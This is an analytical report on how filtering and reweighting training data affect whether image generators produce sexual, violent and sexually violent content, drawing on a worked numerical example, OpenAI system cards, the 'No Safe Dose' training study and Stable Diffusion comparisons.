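The invented collection of 1,000 images shows why a filter can remove most images of sexual violence and still leave sex and violence more strongly linked in the data. The collection has 100 sexual images and 50 violent ones, including 20 that are both. If a filter removes 90% of the sexual images at random and nothing else, ten sexual images remain, two of them violent. Together with the 30 violent images that are not sexual, there are now 32 violent images among the 910 that remain.

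If sex and violence were independent in what remains, the expected number of images with both would be 10 × 32 / 910, or about 0.35. The actual number is 2, so the ratio to chance is:

2 / 0.35 ≈ 5.7

Before filtering, 20% of sexual images were violent, compared with 5% of the whole collection, a ratio of 4. Filtering cut the number of images that were both sexual and violent tenfold, but 20% of the remaining sexual images were violent. The violent share of the whole collection fell to about 3.5%, because the filter removed 18 violent images. The ratio therefore rose to about 5.7, and PMI, its natural logarithm, rose from 1.39 to 1.74.

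The share of violent images that are sexual, however, falls from 40% to about 6%. A developer could accurately report that the filter had cut the number of sexually violent images by 90%, even though the statistical link between sex and violence had grown stronger. The number of images determines how many examples a model can learn from, while the link describes how unevenly those examples are distributed. Experiments are needed to determine how much each affects a model's output.

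Adding a second filter that removes 90% of violent images, whether or not they are sexual, would bring the total reduction in images with both sex and violence to 99%, leaving an average of 0.2. The ratio of that number to the number expected by chance would rise again, to about 6.7.

These examples assume that the filters miss images at random, but real filters miss some kinds of image more often than others. Suppose the sexual filter removes 90 of the 100 sexual images but catches only 14 of the 20 violent ones. Six of the ten remaining sexual images would then be violent, and the ratio to chance would be about 15. If it caught all 20, none of the ten would be violent. Recall for sexual images is 90% in every case, so recall alone does not show how much sexual violence remains.

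OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) shows how uneven a classifier's recall can be. It describes a different classifier, which checks the model's finished pictures for nudity and sexual content. At one stage of development, this classifier caught 89.8% of such pictures in data from early users, but only 24 of 64 in a deliberately hard set. Many pictures in the hard set had a small sexual area in an otherwise harmless scene. OpenAI then trained the classifier further on pictures with small sexual areas pasted in, and made it check three overlapping parts of each picture. After these changes, it caught 93.9% of the sexual pictures from early users and 50 of the 64 in the hard set. OpenAI did not test whether violence in a picture affected detection.

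### Weights that would make sex and violence independent

A different set of weights could remove the excess overlap between two concepts. For each image, let s record whether it is sexual and v whether it is violent. The weight is the share of images expected to have that combination by chance, divided by the share that actually has it:

w = P(s) × P(v) / P(s,v)

In the invented collection, images that are both sexual and violent get a weight of 0.10 × 0.05 / 0.02, or 0.25. Images that are violent but not sexual get 0.90 × 0.05 / 0.03, or 1.5. Images that are sexual but not violent get about 1.19, and images that are neither get about 0.98.

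The table compares these weights with filtering and with an exact version of OpenAI's weights. All the numbers are illustrative, and the weighted rows show how much each group would count in training.

| Treatment | Both | Sexual only | Violent only | Neither | Total | Ratio to chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original collection | 20 | 80 | 30 | 870 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| Remove 90% of sexual images at random | 2 | 8 | 30 | 870 | 910 | 5.7 |
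| The same filter, then exact OpenAI weights | 18.2 | 72.8 | 27.3 | 791.7 | 910 | 4.0 |
| Independence weights, no filter | 5 | 95 | 45 | 855 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

In the third row, the two surviving images with both kinds of content count as 18.2 images and make up 2% of the weighted data, the same share as in the original. OpenAI's deliberately weak classifier would not correct the data this fully. If it could not tell sexual images from others, its weights would leave the ratio at 5.7. If it could partly tell them apart, the ratio would be between 5.7 and 4.

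Independence weights lower the ratio to 1 while keeping the total weight of sexual images at 100 and of violent images at 50. But all 20 images with both kinds of content stay in the training data. The model would learn less from each of them but might still produce similar pictures on request. The method is better suited to stopping a model from adding unrequested violence to sexual pictures than to making it unable to depict sexual violence. A developer could also filter the data first and then weight the remaining images.

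The main practical difficulty with independence weights is that they need labels for both sex and violence on every image, whereas OpenAI's weights need neither label once the filters have run. Suppose a detector misses the violence in 10 of the 20 sexual images that contain it, and makes no other mistakes. The 10 images it labels correctly would get a weight of 0.4, while the 10 it misses would be treated as non-violent sexual images and get a weight of about 1.07. After weighting, sex and violence would still appear together about 2.9 times as often as expected by chance, down from 4 times, but the ratio calculated from the developer's labels would be 1.

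### DALL·E 3 and later models

OpenAI loosened its broad filters for DALL·E 3, released in 2023. It still tried to remove the most explicit sexual and violent pictures and some hate symbols, but relied more on narrower filters for categories it considered especially important. The system card gives graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery as examples. The change let OpenAI keep more training data and was meant to reduce the bias against depicting women, who had been over-represented among the sexual images the filters removed.

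The card says this change "lowered the threshold" on the broad filters. Lowering the score at which a classifier flags an image would normally remove more images, but OpenAI reports that the training dataset grew, so the phrase must mean that the filters became less strict. The card gives no figures for how much data the change added or how far it reduced the bias, and it does not mention a separate filter for sexual violence.

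With looser filters, OpenAI has to rely more on safeguards that act after training. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce nudity and sexual content, and it occasionally sexualised people, particularly women, in response to ordinary prompts. One of the three example prompts in OpenAI's card describes a threatening scene. This is the card's closest evidence of violence leading to unrequested sexual content, but it is a single example, and the card doesn't report how often this happens. The other two prompts describe nothing violent, so the threat may not have contributed to the sexual content.

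To reduce such results, OpenAI had its classifier check each finished picture. If it found sexual content, the system ran the prompt again and steered the model away from images the classifier would flag. On prompts designed to provoke unintended sexual content, the released version produced it 0.7% of the time. The card gives no starting rate for those prompts, and the 0.7% figure reflects all the safeguards together, so readers cannot tell from it how much the training-data filters contributed.

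It is also unclear whether the looser filters fixed the shortage of women. In the trial of the early version, pictures of people showed mostly young white women. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator that replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, reports that 86% of DALL·E 3's pictures of individuals showed men, compared with 79% for the new model. The results probably differ because the trial used whatever early users asked for, while the later test used prompts such as "a doctor" that left gender open. Measuring the effect of filtering would require giving the same prompts to models that differ only in their training data, as OpenAI did with GLIDE.

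The addendum lists safeguards for prompts and finished pictures, but none for training data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) doesn't discuss filtering training data either. It reports that in standard mode, 685 of 3,112 pictures (22%) made from prompts designed to break the rules did break them. Checks on the prompt and the picture together caught 96.1% of those 685. The figures combine every kind of violation, so they don't show how many pictures involved sex, violence or both.

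OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) discusses training data only in general terms. OpenAI used safety classifiers to prevent or reduce harmful and sensitive content, including sexual content involving minors. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), for OpenAI's video model, uses nearly the same wording. The Images 2.5 card doesn't give the share of data removed, the thresholds, any weighting, or the effect on different groups of people.

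The card's table gives separate results for sexual and violent prompts designed to break the rules, but only for one of the release's two models.

| Type of prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence or gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |

Sexual prompts were handled mainly by blocking, while most violent prompts led to a safe picture. This difference doesn't show that training removed the model's ability to depict violence but not sex, because the prompts may have differed in how explicit they were, and OpenAI's rules allow more violence than sexual content. OpenAI has generally permitted violence in artistic or fictional settings since the 2025 model. The card has no category for pictures that are both sexual and violent.

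OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. At that volume, a fault in one image per million would affect 4,000 images a week.

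## An image model trained on seven mixtures of safe and unsafe data

OpenAI compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one but published no rates. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model from scratch on seven different training sets and published how many unsafe pictures each version produced. More unsafe training data led to more unsafe output, but a model trained only on pictures labelled safe still produced many unsafe ones.

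The study reports separate rates for violence, sexual content and nudity. It doesn't report how many pictures are both sexual and violent, although the team could probably count them from its data.

### The seven training sets

About 7.9 million different training pictures came from three public collections of AI-generated images, two made with Flux and one with Midjourney. Friedrich works at a German university and at Black Forest Labs, the company behind Flux.

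The team identified unsafe pictures with LlavaGuard, a model that checks a picture against a written safety policy, rates it safe or unsafe, and assigns it a category. It flagged 96,000 pictures, or 1.2%. Of these, 37.5% were in the weapons and drugs category, 27.9% in nudity, 14.3% in violence and 13.7% in sexual content. The team then made the seven sets by removing unsafe pictures, copying them or drawing smaller samples.

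| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures, including copies | Unsafe rate of the model's output |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

The extra unsafe pictures in the 8.2 and 8.6 million sets are all copies of the original 96,000. The team drew equal numbers of copies from each of the nine categories, which changed the categories' proportions. Counting copies, the 8.6 million set has about seven times as many violent pictures as the original collection but only four times as many in the nudity category. The self-harm category started with only about 200 pictures, so each of those appears several hundred times.

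The model, PRX, has 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Every version trained with the same settings for 100,000 steps, on 256 pictures at a time. Each then made 10,000 pictures from the same prompts. Of these prompts, 1,000 were ordinary and 9,000 were adversarial, meaning chosen to draw out unsafe pictures. There were 1,000 adversarial prompts for each category, many of them from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models and prompts.

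### Proportion or number

A larger dataset with the same share of unsafe pictures contains more of them, so comparing ordinary datasets can't show whether the share or the number matters. The team separated the two by holding each constant while varying the other.

With the share of unsafe pictures fixed at 1.2%, cutting the collection from 7.9 million pictures to 1 million reduced the number of unsafe ones from 96,000 to about 12,000. The unsafe rate went from 20.6% to 21.5%, a difference that could be chance. The team then put all 96,000 unsafe pictures into a set of 1 million, which raised their share to 9.6% without changing their number. The unsafe rate rose to 26.2%, almost the same as for the set of 8.6 million with the same share. The set of 100,000 pictures is an exception, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to its lack of variety.

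However, the model trained on the small set also saw each unsafe picture more often. Both sets had 96,000 unsafe pictures, but every model saw 25.6 million pictures in training, counting repeats, so each unsafe picture came up about three times with the large set and about 26 times with the small one. The extra repetition could explain the higher rate just as well as the larger share of unsafe pictures could.

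To test this, the team trained another model on data that was 0.6% unsafe, for 200,000 steps instead of 100,000. Doubling the exposure barely changed the unsafe rate, which went from 18.4% to 18.8%. The model had then seen about as many unsafe pictures, counting repeats, as the 1.2% model had after normal training, which had an unsafe rate of 20.0% on the same 4,000 prompts. This suggests that the share of unsafe data matters more than the number of unsafe pictures seen, but the 1.2-point gap between the two models could be chance. The team also did not train a 0% model for 200,000 steps, so it can't rule out that longer training itself lowers the unsafe rate, which would have hidden some of the effect of exposure.

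The distinction matters little to a developer with a fixed training budget, because removing unsafe pictures lowers both their share of the data and how often the model trains on them.

The effect levels off as the share rises. The team fitted a curve to the seven results, where p is the unsafe share of the training data in percent:

unsafe rate = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

The curve never rises above about 27%, and it reaches half of its increase at a share of 1.2%. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that uncurated data already causes half of the possible damage. That figure is too precise, because three of the seven points have a share of 1.2% and their unsafe rates range from 20.6% to 23.5%. Among the large sets, the 1.2% share produced about 40% of the increase seen at 9.6%.

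The team also describes the rise from 1.2% unsafe training data to 20.6% unsafe output as a 17-fold amplification. This is misleading, because 16.6% of the output was unsafe even when the training data contained no flagged pictures, and nine in ten of the test prompts were adversarial.

### Ordinary prompts and picture quality

The effect of the training data appeared only with adversarial prompts.

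| Unsafe share of the large training sets | Unsafe rate, ordinary prompts | Unsafe rate, adversarial prompts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

On ordinary prompts, the seven models produced between 5 and 15 flagged pictures per 1,000, with no trend across the mixtures. Friedrich and colleagues treat these flags as classifier noise and call contamination "invisible to benign users". A test of this size could easily miss a small effect, such as a rise from 1% to 2%, but a large effect on ordinary prompts is unlikely for this model.

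Most of the captions in this study came from software that describes the picture or from the prompts that produced it, so they probably mention a weapon or a wound when the picture shows one. A model trained on such captions can learn to show violence when a prompt asks for it. Alt text from the web often leaves the violence out, so a model trained on it may be more likely to add violence to sexual pictures when the prompt doesn't ask for it. The study did not test that kind of data.

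Removing the unsafe pictures did not measurably reduce image quality. The team had each model make 30,000 pictures from captions of everyday photographs and compared them with real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how much two sets of pictures differ. The 0% model scored 28.1 and the 1.2% model 27.9, where lower is better. Scores for how well the pictures fit their captions were also nearly identical, at 0.261 and 0.260. Because the captions described everyday photographs, the test would not detect a loss of quality in subjects that the filter makes rarer in the training data, such as artistic nudes or war photography.

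### Differences between training runs

Two models trained on the same data can differ because training starts from random numbers and uses the pictures in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. The team trained the 0% and 1.2% models with five seeds each, and generated five sets of 10,000 pictures with every model.

The models trained on the 1.2% set averaged between 21.6% and 22.0%. Those trained on the 0% set varied more, from 14.5% to 19.3%. The overall averages were 21.8% and 17.7%, and the 4.1-point gap between them was about the same as in the main experiment.

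The published 95% interval for the 0% set, 16.7% to 18.8%, is too narrow because it treats 25 batches of pictures as independent when they came from only five trained models. Using the five models' averages gives about 15.3% to 20.1%, which is still below the range for the 1.2% set, so the main finding holds. In the published table of these results, the first row and first column are identical for both training sets, which may be a copying error. If so, the team's estimate of how much variation comes from training and how much from generating the pictures is unreliable.

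The spread for the 0% set matters most when comparing single models, because a difference of two or three points between two models trained on filtered data could come from the seed.

### What remains after filtering

Friedrich and colleagues use "the floor" to mean the unsafe rate of a model trained on filtered data, and tested several explanations for it. The training data for each model in the table contained no pictures that the stated filter flagged.

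| Change to the 0% model | Unsafe rate |
|---|---:|
| None | 16.6% |
| Keep only pictures that four classifiers call safe | 13.6% |
| Train on real web pictures | 23.1% |
| Use CLIP to read the prompts | 14.7% |
| Use Safe-CLIP to read the prompts | 9.6% |
| Fine-tune on safe pictures | 25.3% |

#### Pictures the filter missed

LlavaGuard could have missed unsafe pictures, so the team ran three more classifiers over the training data and kept only the pictures that all four classified as safe. This removed another 14.7% of the pictures but lowered the unsafe rate only to 13.6%, a drop small enough to be due to the choice of random seed.

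Most of the extra removals came from one classifier, Llama Guard 3 Vision, which flagged 12.8% of the full collection, while the other two flagged about 2% each. It may classify single pictures poorly. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, describe it as a safeguard for conversations that include images. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *LlavaGuard*, found that it caught fewer than 1% of the unsafe pictures in their test set. That result is hard to reconcile with the 12.8% flagged here, unless the *LlavaGuard* team set up the classifier differently.

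At least two of the three extra classifiers flagged 80,366 pictures, or 1.0%, in the supposedly clean training set. Friedrich and colleagues consider this far too few to explain the floor. Yet LlavaGuard had removed only slightly more, 96,000, and those pictures raised the unsafe rate by four percentage points when they were left in. Missed pictures could therefore explain the three-point drop under the stricter filter, but they don't explain the remaining 13.6% well unless all four classifiers missed the same kinds of picture.

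#### Real web pictures

The team also drew 1.5 million real pictures from MONET, whose makers had already filtered it with three NSFW detectors. LlavaGuard flagged 0.94% of them, and 6.1% triggered at least one of the four classifiers. Those figures also cover weapons, hate and other categories, so they do not measure how much sexual material MONET's filters missed. But the safety checker released with Stable Diffusion, which looks for NSFW content, flagged 1.2%. These could be false alarms or sexual pictures that the earlier detectors missed.

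The team removed the real pictures that LlavaGuard flagged and trained a model on the rest. Its unsafe rate was 23.1%, well above the range for models trained on synthetic pictures, so the floor is not specific to AI-generated training data. The real dataset's smaller size doesn't explain the higher rate, because a model trained on 769,000 synthetic pictures scored 15.3%. The rate may be higher because real pictures contain more borderline material, or because the model learned to make more realistic pictures, which LlavaGuard may flag more readily.

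#### The text encoder

PRX normally uses the language model T5-Gemma to turn the prompt into numbers. Replacing it with CLIP's text encoder lowered the unsafe rate slightly, to 14.7%. In their study of sexualised output, Wolfe and colleagues left open how much CLIP's text encoder contributes to such pictures. This comparison gives no evidence that the encoder makes a generator less safe overall, but it used mostly adversarial prompts, while Wolfe and colleagues used innocent ones.

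Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP with extra safety training, lowered the rate to 9.6%. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) describes using a language model to write matching safe and unsafe sentences, making pictures from them, and training CLIP to break its link between unsafe words or pictures and unsafe concepts. With Safe-CLIP, the model trained on the unfiltered 1.2% set had an unsafe rate of 13.0%, lower than that of the filtered model with its normal encoder. Changing the encoder therefore reduced the rate more than filtering did, but doing both reduced it most.

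Friedrich and colleagues report a 42% reduction with Safe-CLIP compared with T5-Gemma. The reduction is about 35% compared with ordinary CLIP, which has the same design as Safe-CLIP. Part of the reduction may come from the image model following prompts less closely, since the score for how well pictures fit their captions fell from 0.258 to 0.252.

#### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

Developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small, carefully chosen set. The team fine-tuned all seven models on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers classified as safe. Every model's unsafe rate rose, by 4.0 to 9.6 points. The 0% model went from 16.6% to 25.3%, and the 1.2% model went from 20.6% to 26.6%. The gap between them shrank from about 4 points to 1.3, so fine-tuning eliminated most of the benefit of removing the original 1.2%.

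Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes generated images more realistic, which raises the measured unsafe rate even when the new data is safe. The original procedure was also extreme: it trained the model on each picture about 1,600 times. When the team repeated it on the Safe-CLIP model, the generated images had many visual errors that LlavaGuard flagged as unsafe. A run one twentieth as long still raised the 0% model's unsafe rate by 8.7 points and the Safe-CLIP model's by 9.4, so the effect does not depend on the long schedule.

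Growing realism might also explain why newer public models produce unsafe images more often. The team gave its prompts to 17 models with downloadable weights, released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the unsafe rate rose by about 6 points a year. Hate and self-harm rose fastest, while nudity stayed flat; the team did not plot violence separately. This pattern would make sense if developers filtered only nudity from their training data, but the models differ in too many ways for the trend to establish a cause.

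#### False alarms

None of these tests rules out that LlavaGuard misjudged some of the output. Helff and colleagues' results imply that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe pictures in its own test set, which included many borderline cases. If it was as inaccurate on pictures made from adversarial prompts, only about 10% of the 0% model's pictures from those prompts would be unsafe, instead of 18.3%.

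LlavaGuard seems especially prone to flagging malformed images as unsafe. A quarter of the way through training, it flagged 29% or 34% of the 0% model's images, depending on the seed, and almost the same share of the 1.2% model's. Both rates fell as training continued. A model seems unlikely to have learned more about unsafe subjects early in training than by the end, so LlavaGuard probably flagged many of the early images because they were malformed.

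False alarms are a weaker objection to the main finding, because they should affect all the models similarly. The other three classifiers also gave the 1.2% model a higher unsafe rate than the 0% model. The rate rose from 9.2% to 11.0% with Llama Guard, from 19.3% to 22.9% with ShieldGemma 2, and from 9.2% to 12.0% with Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

### Violence, sexual content and nudity

Models trained on the large sets made more pictures in all three categories that matter most here as the unsafe share rose. The table gives each category as a percentage of the 10,000 pictures a model made. The figures for the sets of 1 million come from the first version of *No Safe Dose*, published in May 2026.

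| Label | 0%, large set | 1.2%, large set | 9.6%, large set | 1.2%, 1 million set | 9.6%, 1 million set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Violence | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% | 6.82% | 6.81% |
| Sexual content | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% | 2.56% | 4.54% |
| Nudity | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% | 3.70% | 5.73% |

When the share of unsafe data in the large training sets rose from 0% to 9.6%, the share of generated pictures labelled as nudity rose by 87%, sexual content by 62% and violence by 43%. Weapons were the largest category in the unsafe training data, but their share of the output rose by only 0.76 points. Friedrich and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose what to filter by its effect on output rather than by how common it is in the training data.

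The result for violence is weaker than it looks. In the 1 million sets, raising the unsafe share from 1.2% to 9.6% sharply increased sexual content and nudity but left violence unchanged. This is arguably the cleaner comparison, because the two sets are the same size, have no added copies and contain roughly the same mix of unsafe categories.

Violence also depended on the size of the training set. At an unsafe share of 1.2%, it rose from 5.47% with the large set to 6.82% with 1 million pictures and 8.64% with 100,000, the highest of any model. Sexual content and nudity were both lower with the smaller sets. These opposite changes partly cancel out in the total, so the overall unsafe rate seemed not to depend on size between 1 million and 8 million pictures. The finding that only the unsafe share matters therefore does not hold for individual categories.

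One possible reason is that models trained on fewer pictures generate more distorted bodies, which LlavaGuard misclassifies as injuries. Another is chance variation between training runs, since each column of the table describes a single model. Either way, the evidence that filtering reduces sexual output is stronger than the evidence that it reduces violent output.

### One label per picture

LlavaGuard's instructions call for one category per picture, the one "best describing" it, so a picture that is both sexual and violent counts under only one of those labels. The published rates are consistent with this. For the 0% model, the rates for the nine categories add up to 16.56%, which matches its overall unsafe rate of 16.6%. For the large 9.6% set, they add up to 26.36%.

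LlavaGuard's policy has no rule for choosing a category when an image fits more than one. A depiction of sexual assault could fit the categories for violence, sexual content or nudity, and arguably those for humiliation and crime. If the choice depended on small details, the number of images in each category could differ between models even if sex and violence appeared together equally often.

Labels often differ from the subject of the prompt. In a sample of 609 unsafe pictures from a 0% model, 68 (11%) came from self-harm prompts, but only 1.4% of the 0% model's unsafe pictures carried the self-harm label. Most of the unsafe pictures from those prompts must have received other labels, such as violence or nudity.

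For the large 9.6% set, 7.11% of the pictures carried the violence label and 8.95% carried one of the two sexual labels. The share that were both sexual and violent could be from zero to 16%, or higher if some of those pictures carried other labels. For the 0% model, the range is zero to 10%. These ranges are too wide to tell from the published rates whether filtering weakened, strengthened or did not change the link between sex and violence.

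Even with better labels, the training sets would not isolate the link between sex and violence, because the team added or removed all nine categories together. The 0% set left out sexual pictures, violent pictures and pictures that were both. No set removed only the pictures that combined sex and violence.

### What new labels could show

The team released its models, pictures and labels to approved researchers, who could measure the overlap between sexual and violent content without training anything. ShieldGemma 2, Google's image classifier, would be a good starting point. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) explains that the classifier checks a picture against one policy at a time and gives a separate score for each, so the same picture can count as both sexual and violent. The team already ran it on all of its roughly 1 million generated pictures but published only overall rates. If the team saved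 the score for each policy, researchers could count the pictures flagged as both without any new labelling.

The most informative comparison would use one kind of prompt at a time. A researcher could check whether the model trained on unsafe data made more sexual pictures from violence prompts than the 0% model did, and more violent pictures from sexual prompts. One problem with Giakoumoglou and colleagues' study was that some prompts may have mentioned both subjects. Here every model received the same prompts, so their wording could not explain a difference between models.

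A single batch has only 1,000 violence prompts, which would be too few. But repeated runs with different seeds should produce 25,000 pictures from those prompts for each of the 0% and 1.2% training sets, enough to detect a fairly small change.

ShieldGemma's labels would need checking by hand. In Google's own test, 80% of the images it labeled violent were violent, and 88% of those it labeled sexual were sexual. Its violence policy covers gore, extreme injury and the moment of death, so ShieldGemma would probably miss most of the aggression in pornography. Its sexual policy includes sexual assault, so it could label an assault without visible injury as sexual but not violent.

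Classifiers also disagree about how much counts as violence. When Google's team had LlavaGuard apply ShieldGemma's policy, LlavaGuard flagged every picture Google had labeled violent, but only 40% of the pictures it flagged had that label. Researchers should therefore report the overlap under more than one definition of violence.

The same approach could be used to count the pictures in real web data that are both sexual and violent. All four classifiers have already processed the 1.5 million pictures from MONET, and separate scores for sex and violence would show how many are sexual, violent, both or neither, a breakdown missing from the LAION audits. The share that are both would be lower than in an unfiltered crawl because MONET's makers had already removed most sexual pictures.

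### Whether the model combines safe pictures into unsafe ones

The first version of the study attributed the floor mainly to the text encoder. The later version instead points to the part of the model that draws the picture and its ability to combine things it learned from safe pictures into something unsafe.

The team changed its view partly because of a test on the encoder, T5-Gemma. It calculated the average difference between how the encoder represents 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts, then removed that difference when generating pictures. The unsafe rate went from 15.6% to 16.8%, a change within the margin of error. This shows that no single, simple signal in the encoder produces the floor. The encoder could still contribute in a more complicated way, as the large effect of Safe-CLIP suggests.

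Neither stricter filtering nor real training pictures removed the floor, so the team concluded by elimination that the model must be composing unsafe pictures from parts that had appeared only separately in its training data. But the team never showed this for a particular picture, and false alarms by the classifier could also explain the floor.

Borderline training pictures could also explain unsafe output. LlavaGuard's policy allows weapons in a legal setting, educational pictures of violence, and artistic nudity without visible genitals. A model trained on these might go slightly beyond them and produce unsafe pictures without combining anything. Sethi and colleagues found that small diffusion models can go slightly beyond their training data. Models trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could usually draw one with a radius of 24 pixels when asked, but failed from 27 pixels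 upward. Nobody knows how this translates to nudity or injury.

Composition is still plausible. The experiments with simple shapes show that diffusion models can combine familiar features in new ways. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* also reports that two models, including the widely used SDXL, represent animals, actions, styles and foods in clearly separate groups, which would make them easier to combine. If PRX works similarly, it could learn about bodies from some pictures and injuries from others.

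The team tested only one family of models, although a version three times as large gave nearly the same results, with unsafe rates of 16.3% for the 0% set and 19.7% for the 1.2% set. The unsafe rate for the 0% set also depends heavily on the test, in which 90% of the prompts were adversarial. If only 1% of a service's prompts were adversarial and the rest produced flagged pictures 1% of the time, the overall unsafe rate would be about 1.2% with either training set.

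Examining the floor pictures by hand would show how many are actually unsafe and how many depict a combination. A researcher could then search the training set for pictures similar to those showing a combination, which the team did not do. The strongest test would be to remove one element, such as nudity, from the training data and see whether the model could still produce the combination.

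## Filtering one part of a harmful combination

A developer might try to stop an image model from generating images of sexual violence by removing only the sexual images or only the violent images from its training data. Removing every sexual image would also remove every image of sexual violence. The model would still learn to depict violence from news photographs and film stills, but it would not learn to depict sex and so could not combine the two.

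Removing sexual images works only if the filter finds nearly all of them and the model can't learn to generate sexual content from related images that remain, such as swimwear or artistic nudes. Friedrich and colleagues trained a model only on images that four classifiers had labeled safe, but its unsafe rate was still 13.6%. Unless most of the outputs counted as unsafe were false alarms, at least one of these conditions wasn't met.

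An early public version of the argument concerned child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, released version 2.0 in November 2022. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reports that its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users the company had to block either images of children or pornography, because a model that could generate both would invite disaster. The company chose to remove pornography.

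### Stable Diffusion 2's filter

Stability AI removed training pictures whose LAION NSFW score was above a threshold. The model description on Microsoft Azure gives this threshold as 0.1 and calls it conservative. It is far stricter than the 0.45 LAION later chose for the "research-safe" version of its dataset. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes even 0.2 as conservative and reports that more than 90% of one small LAION subset scores below that.

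The strict threshold also removed many harmless pictures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder for users to generate people. Within weeks, the company released version 2.1, which it made by training version 2.0 further on data with a threshold of 0.98. According to the model card on Hugging Face, the lower-resolution model had 220,000 extra training steps at the new threshold. The higher-resolution model had 55,000 more at the old threshold and then 155,000 at the new one.

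Stability AI says the looser filter still removed adult content and made fewer false alarms. But a threshold of 0.98 removes only pictures that the classifier rates as almost certainly adult content, so it lets in any sexual picture with a lower score. The announcement doesn't give the number of pictures removed at either threshold.

### Nudity and violence compared with version 1

Three studies each gave the same prompts to versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) used 4,703 prompts by real users, sorted into categories such as sexual content and violence, and a separate set of neutral prompts that mentioned nationalities. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made one picture from each of the same 4,703 prompts and counted exposed body parts with a nudity detector. *Image-Perfect Imperfections*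 (2024) made ten pictures from each of 1,334 mostly sexual prompts and ran Stable Diffusion's safety checker on them.

| Study and measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| *Safe Latent Diffusion*: flagged, sexual prompts | 35% (1.4) | 29% (2.0) |
| *Safe Latent Diffusion*: flagged, violent prompts | 43% (1.4) | 44% (2.0) |
| *Safe Latent Diffusion*: nude pictures, neutral prompts | 36% (1.4) | 12% (2.0) |
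| Gong and colleagues: exposed body parts | 646 (1.4) | 485 (2.1) |
| *Image-Perfect Imperfections*: flagged as NSFW | 20.9% (1.5) | 14.4% (2.1) |

Sexual output fell in every comparison, but a good deal remained. Nudity from neutral prompts fell the most, by two thirds, so the filter may work better against unrequested nudity than against sexual images that users request. The 35% and 29% figures are less informative because one of the two classifiers behind them, Q16, is broad and raises a fair number of false alarms.

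The 25% drop in body parts also understates the change, because the detector counted feet, bellies and armpits, which fell by only 14%, from 342 to 294. Female breasts, genitals and buttocks fell by 41%, from 258 to 151.

Violence did not fall, which makes sense because Stability AI's filter targeted only sexual content. For *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, two of the researchers also looked through pictures made from 30 prompts covering five kinds of unsafe content, and found that everything except sexual content stayed at about the same level. None of the three studies counted pictures that were both sexual and violent, so they don't show whether the filter reduced that combination.

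Besides the filter, version 2 also had a new text encoder that was not trained on filtered data, and this could have affected the results in either direction. Some of the remaining nudity seems to come from art. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* found that version 2.1 still linked certain artistic styles with nude figures. Art like this could still teach a model to produce nudity after a filter has removed pornography from the training data.

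In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked instead at what people did with the models. A search of a popular model-sharing site for sexual images returned 128 results for version 2 and at least 179,345 for version 1. This difference greatly exaggerates the filter's effect, because few people used version 2 for anything. Among modified models on the site, there were 0.49 sexual models for every non-sexual one based on version 1, and 0.20 for version 2. The ratio was therefore about 2.4 times as high for version 1, though they note that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may explain part of the difference.

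The two teams draw opposite conclusions about the next model, SDXL. Stability AI did not disclose how it filtered the model's training data. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* found that only 11.3% of SDXL's pictures were flagged and suggests that the company may have filtered the data. Kamachee and colleagues found that SDXL was popular for sexual content and infer that the company had resumed training on it. Neither inference is strong, because a low rate could come from other safeguards and people can add sexual content to a model after its release.

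### Removing children from the training data

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite choice, removing pictures of children and leaving other content in. Child-safety organisations recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow this advice. Removing only known CSAM isn't enough if a model can combine what it learned about children with what it learned about adult sexual content.

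The team chose to filter out images of children because "a person under 18" is narrower and less ambiguous than "sexually explicit conduct". These images included photographs, drawings, paintings and pictures showing only part of a child's body.

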